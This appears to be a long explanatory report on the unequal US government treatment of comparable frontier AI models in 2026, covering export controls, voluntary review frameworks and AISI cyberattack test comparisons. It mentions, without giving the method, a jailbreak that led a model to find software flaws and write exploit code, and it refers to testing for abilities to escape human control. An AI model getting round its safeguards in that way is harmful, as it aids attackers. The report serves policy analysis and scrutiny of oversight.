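# Unequal government treatment of comparable frontier AI models, and what fair oversight requires

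## What counts as treating comparable AI models alike?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, new models from the American developer Anthropic. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explained that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on general sale, although some tests had rated it about as capable of cyberattacks as an earlier Anthropic model. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, triggered the order. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models had them too, according to Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic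 is caught in the crosshairs*. But Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark, according to Constantin's *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (2026), which makes the two look rather less alike.

### The principle and its four parts

The maxim "treat like cases alike" goes back to Aristotle. Economists who study fair division use a strict form of it, in which two people with exactly the same relevant characteristics should receive exactly the same outcome. This form gives no guidance when two cases differ even slightly, and any two frontier models differ in many ways. A usable version has to specify the respect in which the cases are alike. The philosopher Bernard Gert built this requirement into his definition of impartiality, under which a person can be impartial only in a stated respect and towards a stated group. For example, an examiner can be impartial among candidates when marking their scripts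 and still favour one of them socially.

A critic who accuses a government of treating an AI model inconsistently therefore has to supply four things:

1. a comparator, meaning the other model whose treatment serves as the yardstick;
2. a respect in which the two models are alike, such as skill at finding flaws in software;
3. a difference in how the government treated them;
4. the lack of a good reason for that difference.

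The choice of comparator can change what the government is accused of. If Fable 5 is compared with GPT-5.5, the order against it looks like a favour to a competitor. But ITPro reported that Anthropic also argued that most of its own models could uncover the same software flaw, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the directive left all its other models available. If Fable 5 is compared with one of those older models, the government may still have been inconsistent, but not in a way that favoured OpenAI.

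Whether a reason for treating two models differently is good depends on the purpose of the restriction. If the aim is to keep strangers from using a model to break into computers, officials may consider the strength of each model's protections but not the politics of its maker's chief executive. They may also fairly act first on a model they have been warned about, at least until they learn that a competitor's model has the same defect.

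Officials may also have a good reason that outsiders never see. According to Anthropic, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law whom Gold quotes, accepted that national security demands discretion but was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Her objection would stand even if the officials had a good reason.

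Proof of inconsistency also leaves open which model the government got wrong. It could restore consistency by withdrawing both models or by releasing both.

Identical treatment can also violate the principle when the models differ in a relevant way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong protections and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a limited number of trusted partners. The directive banned both. A jailbreak that defeats Fable 5's protections is a reason to act on Fable 5, but a much weaker reason to cut off vetted partners who already had the less protected version, so banning both needs further justification.

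### Capability, risk and conduct

Capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its best performance. Risk is the harm likely to follow from releasing it. Risk depends on capability, but also on safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop people misusing the model) and on what attackers could do without the model. Two models with the same capability score can therefore pose different risks.

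The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, gives some idea of how far safeguards can vary. It summarises two years of work on models released up to October 2025. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but some took much more effort to jailbreak than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

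A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. One of AISI's experiments measured something close to this. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with the help of frontier models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The experiment did not measure how much a second, equally helpful model adds once the first is on sale, which may be very little.

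Much of the public quarrel over Fable 5 was about this distinction. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had seen the research behind the government's decision and found "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", Gold reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that a jailbreak which lets people operate a cyber weapon is serious on any reading. The two remarks are compatible, because Stamos was comparing the jailbreak with what attackers already had, while Sacks was considering the damage a cyber weapon can do. If regulators use only marginal risk, however, the whole restriction falls on the first model to reach a dangerous level, and if that model stays on sale, every later model of equal ability goes unrestricted because it adds so little risk.

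A developer's conduct can affect the risk its models pose. A company that looks for jailbreaks and repairs them quickly, for example, leaves attackers less time to use them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted most of the restrictions, his letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, ITPro noted. That agreement is a relevant reason if it makes harm less likely. Before the events of June, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over changes to its models' guardrails for military use. That dispute is not evidence of whether Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 at attacking a network, and it would need some similar link to the risk of harm before it could justify keeping a model from the public.

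A model's capability profile is its set of measured abilities across several areas of risk, such as cyberattack, biology and autonomy (working without human direction). Progress has been uneven across these areas. In AISI's tests, models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions at the start of 2024, but none completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. Abilities also vary within each area. The models AISI tested could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA useful in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order. One model can therefore lead another on every major benchmark and still be nearly equal to it at the one task that worries a government.

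### An invented example

Suppose two developers sell models named Alder and Birch, and an independent laboratory has tested both with the same tools and computing budget. Its scores are accurate to within about three percentage points.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack tasks completed | 70% | 68% |
| Biology tasks completed | 40% | 75% |
| Autonomy tasks completed | 60% | 30% |
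| Expert hours needed to jailbreak the model for cyberattacks | 5 | 50 |

The government orders Alder off the market and leaves Birch alone. If its concern is cyberattacks, the two models are equally capable of them as far as anyone can measure, and Alder's developer has the first three parts of a complaint. The last row may defeat the fourth part, because Birch is ten times harder to misuse. If Alder's developer then strengthens its safeguards until a jailbreak takes 50 hours, that difference no longer justifies the order, and keeping it in force would be inconsistent.

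If the concern is biology, the order applies to the wrong model. Birch is far more capable in biology, and only much stronger safeguards against biological misuse could explain leaving it on sale. If the concern is autonomy, the principle requires different treatment, because Alder completes twice as many tasks. If a government withdrew both models over autonomy, Birch's developer could complain that its model was treated the same as Alder despite completing half as many tasks.

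An overall score would hide these differences. The three capability scores average 57% for Alder and 58% for Birch, so a regulator looking only at averages would consider the two models nearly identical. Conversely, a badly placed threshold, such as a legal limit of 69% on cyberattack tasks, would separate two models that the laboratory cannot tell apart on those tasks.

### Who does the measuring

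In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and official documents now call the center CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign systems. Nothing on the list allows it to demand, approve or block a model. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release,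 which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security holds the power that stopped Fable 5. It administers the export regulations, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department, can supply evidence for such a decision but does not make it.

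CAISI is also small, and its independence is in doubt. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the closer tie to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot check whether two models were alike.

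AISI, founded in 2023, has a broader remit than CAISI. It tests models for skill in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, for autonomy, and for abilities that could help them escape human control. It also measures how hard safeguards are to evade and studies AI's effects on society. Its legal position is no stronger than CAISI's, because it cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express), but the episode shows how easily a comparison can fail when a tester has one developer's newest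 model and lacks another's.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers to delay or prohibit a model's release, while AISI continues to supply technical evidence. It also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Two equally dangerous models can therefore face different standards even if no official has singled one out.

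Even full access does not guarantee a published comparison. The AI Security Institute wrote that its trends report was meant to show the direction of progress, not to compare specific models or developers.

### Differences between developers, over time and between channels

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are similar products from two companies that the government treated differently. A government can also treat the same model differently over time, which is a fault only if nothing relevant has changed. Most of the controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. They ended after the company added safeguards that blocked the jailbreak in most instances, so the Fable 5 that returned to the market was, for this purpose, a different case from the one that left it. Trump's view had changed earlier. While both models were still unavailable, he was asked whether Anthropic was a national security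 threat and answered, "not now, but a week ago, maybe". His reported answer did not link the change to anything in the models.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has stayed the same. Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, during training, and two checkpoints with the same name can differ in ability.

Differences between channels are harder to see, because each channel may look orderly from the inside. The US government can reach a frontier model by at least four routes:

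- Voluntary testing, which a June 2026 executive order encouraged by asking developers to share their most advanced models before release.
- Export control, which can impose a legal ban on a named model at a few hours' notice or less.
- Procurement, where officials decide what the government itself will buy. CAISI has an agreement to support the testing of AI at that stage, according to NIST.
- Statute. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but California requires developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety problems.

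Each route has its own standard of proof and its own consequences for a developer that refuses. Two equally risky models can be sent down different routes, so that one company faces a ban while the other receives only a request. Axios, in *AI+ Government* (2026), described the combination of export controls, voluntary frameworks and procurement guidelines as a "shadow AI policy" with few published standards. The voluntary route has written criteria, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released them in September, a month after finishing them.

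Different kinds of government action can also lead to similar results. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a group of American companies to use Mythos 5, and on the same day OpenAI put a new model on limited release, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Customers outside the chosen groups could use neither model. But Anthropic was working under a letter from the Commerce Secretary that set out who could have its model without an export licence, while OpenAI was complying with a request.

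## What did the US government do to each developer's models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by legal order three days after their release, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before that model launched. Both interventions came after an executive order had promised a voluntary review system but before the system was completed in August. The companies also limited some releases on their own initiative, and those decisions need to be recorded separately from government actions.

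### Before June

In April Anthropic announced that it would give a new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. They could use it to strengthen their defences against cyberattack before the technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic made this decision itself and chose the members of the partner programme, Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The administration sped up its work on AI security after Anthropic warned that the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

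OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general sale by 12 June, when Anthropic cited it as a widely available model that could match what Fable 5 had done in the disputed jailbreak. News reports of the June events mention no government restriction on it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the later request over GPT-5.6 as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. If that is right, the government made no such request before GPT-5.5 launched. Officials may still have tested the model privately, because OpenAI had an agreement that allowed it.

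That agreement dated from August 2024, when CAISI announced research and testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, new agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release, and developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST.

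Anthropic and OpenAI therefore entered June on the same formal footing, each with a voluntary testing agreement with the same office.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after weeks of infighting in his administration over how restrictive and mandatory the order's testing programme should be. An earlier draft had asked developers to submit their models 90 days ahead. IAPP noted that the signed version cut this to 30 days.

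*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

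The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer would be able to:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days in the second item count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. A model could spend 30 days with the government and then some weeks with partners before the public gets access. The third item resembles Project Glasswing, except that officials would now help pick the members.

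In some cases, wide access is also a goal of the order, which directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3(c), which the White House has cited ever since, states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that believed officials were applying the framework unevenly could not sue on the basis of the order itself.

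The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. None of the order's review system existed on 12 June. The benchmark and the framework were due by 1 August.

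### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, with Mythos 5 going only to Glasswing partners. The company says that in the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups worked with it to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. American officials therefore had a chance to examine the safeguards before Fable 5's public release.

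Researchers at Amazon used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government issued the directive after learning of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the finding was.

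The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Edge Singapore reported that it was a private letter requiring the company to get US permission before any foreign national could use either model. According to Fortune (2026), the requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. It took effect immediately, and the company switched both models off that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

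Anthropic complied but objected. It said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the letter met none of these conditions. It also described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

After two weeks of negotiation, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a set of US organisations, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The foreign members of Glasswing still had no access, and neither did Fable 5's users. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, though only to a vetted group.

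Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. However, it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the protections in place when the order arrived.

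The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

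Anthropic published a longer list of its own the same day, describing it as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- Early access. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen government partners will receive both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff on hand during the tests.
- Information. The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
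- Resources. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant allocation of computing power.
- A common standard. It will work with the government and competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The first two items mostly elaborate on the requirements in Lutnick's letter. The third goes beyond the letter's conditions as Reuters reported them. Anthropic also asked for rules written into strong regulation and "applied equally across frontier model developers", which was also a complaint about unequal treatment.

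Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline, and customers of the big cloud platforms waited somewhat longer. On 11 July, Mythos 5 was still open only to some "trusted" US organisations, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Anthropic was working with the government on which US and foreign partners it could readmit.

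### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before its launch, earlier than the public dates suggest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that this work had started before Anthropic took its models offline. On 24 June Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

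Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was how the administration now handled models of that calibre.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI opened a limited preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. The preview covered Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's. So for about two weeks, OpenAI withheld Terra from general release at the government's request while openly selling GPT-5.5, which it considered roughly as good. But the two may not have been equal in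 cyber capability, which was what worried officials. OpenAI was comparing their general performance, and it also reported strong gains in cyber capability for all three new models when they had more time to reason.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers had to be cleared first, and that in practice OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. According to Axios, the company had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve each customer. Altman welcomed the testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as reported in TechCentral's *US government puts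 GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

Besides the government's request, OpenAI cited uncertainty about its own risk thresholds as a reason for a phased release. It had concluded that Sol did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model. Without the government's request, OpenAI might still have staged the release to some degree, but individual customers probably would not have needed approval.

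CAISI ran the additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later said that the company made "many changes" as a result. When testers found something, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was desirable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI put all three models on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

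The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement reported in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official cited the disclaimer in the June order and called any testing or meetings voluntary.

This is accurate as a description of the order, and OpenAI also called what it had received a request. But the denial does not dispute that officials asked for the limit, commented on customers and tested the model before the broad launch. Lutnick also reportedly wanted every relevant office to approve GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which nobody grants approval. OpenAI did not refuse, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. In an interview with 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center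 for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She thought companies had no real room to decline once the White House considered a model a security risk.

The government continued to play a role in choosing customers after GPT-5.6's launch. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could join Glasswing and Daybreak, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again said that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). If CNBC's sources were right, the government was treating the two developers' restricted programmes in much the same way by mid-July.

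The two June cases still affected the developers differently. Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, with a few hours' notice and under a legal prohibition. OpenAI, after a month of talks, delayed products that had never been available to the public, and it could tell customers to expect a wider release within weeks.

### The unpublished August framework

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. They apparently had not seen the final details before a White House briefing on 4 August, which Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also attended. The companies present agreed to the arrangement.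 The administration gave the details only to attendees and declined to publish them, although it had not classified the whole document.

What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- Scope. The framework applies to closed models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private, if they show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. According to one person familiar with the briefing, it clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
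- Timing. A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want a version as close as possible to the one it will launch, rather than an early checkpoint.
- Reviewers. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- Security. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff, which would mean that a company could not freely use its own new model while the government examined it.

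Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Presidential advisers told companies at the meeting that the government would not start voluntary tests of them for now. The list of trusted partners remains secret. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick reportedly shared the lead. Several attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, even though a White House official had told CBS News that the framework was final.

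Because the criteria are secret, a company that did not attend the meeting has to decide whether to volunteer a model without knowing them, as Semafor observed. The framework also leaves its main terms undefined, so officials can include one model and exclude a similar one, and outsiders would have no text to cite as proof of inconsistency. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had acted against Anthropic.

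### Releases from July to December

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its leading model, to the public in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Reuters report on both launches describes the government's role in OpenAI's release but mentions no government role in SpaceXAI's. This is weak evidence that the government had no role, because the May agreement with xAI allowed CAISI to test such a model before release and nothing required either side to announce the testing.

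GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case after July. It is built for long tasks, which it splits among several AI agents working for hours or days. Altman demonstrated it to White House and regulatory officials in Washington around the time the framework was completed. In *오픈AI 차세대 모델 아스트라, 美 정부 ‘사전 위험 검증’ 첫 시험대*, 민 (2026) expected it to be the first real trial of pre-release review. Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". He called the review productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

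Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical cyber capability, a level GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Developers also stage releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did in April, so a phased rollout alone is not evidence of government pressure. The public accounts show that there was a voluntary review before release, but not that officials asked for the phases or chose the first customers.

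OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its own safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company made this decision, so it does not count as government treatment, although to customers it looks like the June restrictions because a finished model is unavailable.

The government's treatment of Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder and the later Claude models is less clear. Lutnick's letter of 30 June covered Anthropic's future models, and Anthropic had promised early access to any that materially advanced the frontier in sensitive areas, so its later releases came under a standing arrangement with the government. Google DeepMind had a testing agreement with CAISI, and both Google and Meta attended the August briefing. These facts do not establish whether officials reviewed, delayed or limited a particular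 release. Because the system is voluntary and confidential, the public may not learn of a review unless the developer or an official discloses it.

### The record by model

In the table, "none reported" describes the public accounts of a release, and does not mean that officials took no action.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Action | Legal form | Before or after release | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
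| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | Anthropic limited access to selected partners | Company's own decision | At release | No government action |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | On general sale by 12 June | None reported | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 12 June | Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic switched the model off for everyone | Export control, by private letter | After, by three days | Controls for 18 days; model offline for 19 |
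| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 12 June | Same order; partial approval for some US organisations on 26 June | Export control, by private letter | After, by three days | Offline for 14 days; controls for 18; access still limited on 11 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI | 26 June | White House offices asked OpenAI to limit access; about 20 approved companies at first | Request | Before | 13 days |
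| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | Week of 6 July | None reported | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Rollout from 3 September | Government review, then a phased rollout | Voluntary review | Before | Framework allows up to 30 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | September | OpenAI withheld the model | Company's own decision | Before | No government action |
| Gemini 4, Muse Wonder, later Claude models | Google, Meta, Anthropic | July to December | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

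## Were the models equally capable of cyberattacks?

GPT-5.5 was about as capable as the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that outside testers examined. It trailed the version Anthropic gave its partners, at least in exploitation (turning a known software flaw into a working attack). There is much weaker evidence that it trailed in finding flaws. The models restricted in June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were newer. Mythos 5 was modestly stronger still, and Fable 5 was built on the same underlying model. Testers often switch off safeguards, so their scores measure capability rather than risk.

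### The spring tests

AISI gives models two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a target system, with four levels of difficulty up to "expert". Its cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

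AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI then tested GPT-5.5, which finished in 2 of 10 attempts and also averaged around 22 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were well ahead of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

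All four percentages fit 105 attempts per model, or 21 tasks tried five times each. If that is how AISI got them, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. AISI's April post had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, which would have put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, so the order of the two models depends on which AISI figure for Mythos Preview one uses.

The press concluded that the two models were similarly capable, which was reasonable given the results available in early May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview, and said Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview so tightly, because OpenAI was already selling a model with similar scores.

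### The newer checkpoint

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both got stuck in its ordinary office-computing section, before they reached the industrial equipment.

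The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic had also released the newer checkpoint to its partners. The spring comparison was therefore between GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, and an internal version of Mythos Preview weaker than the one used outside the company. AISI itself pointed out this problem.

GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones also rose, from 2 completed attempts to 3, but the reason is unclear. The Decoder's description of AISI's chart labels the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's name for a variant with looser restrictions, so AISI may have tested a different version of that model too.

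### What ten runs can prove

With only ten attempts per model, even a difference as large as six completed runs to two could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two models at least as unevenly as in the actual result. That proportion is the p-value, and researchers conventionally treat a difference as statistically significant if it is below 0.05.

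In the first comparison, the two models succeeded five times combined in 20 runs. They split those successes 3 to 2, which is as even as a split of five can be. Every possible result is therefore at least as uneven as this one, so p is 1.0.

Mythos Preview succeeded in six runs and GPT-5.5 in two, for a total of eight successes in 20 runs. Eight successes can fall among 20 runs in 125,970 ways, and Mythos Preview gets six or more in 10,695 of them, or 8.5%. GPT-5.5 could equally have come out ahead by that much, so the figure doubles to give a p-value of about 0.17.

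| Simulation and version of Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.0 |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint, GPT-5.5's first score | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.17 |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint, GPT-5.5's later score | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.21 |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but ten runs per model would miss most real differences. If one model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, the other must succeed in at least 8 for p to fall below 0.05. If the models' true success rates were 60% and 20%, a tester would need about 27 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result of 3 against 2 is therefore not good evidence of parity, because it is also compatible with a large lead for either model.

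A version of the test that combines the two simulations, but compares runs only within each one, gives a p-value of about 0.03 with GPT-5.5's first score on The Last Ones and about 0.07 with its later score. This is moderate evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better at these two simulations. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but would provide little evidence about the models' performance on other networks. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalised a model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

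### Tests that were too easy

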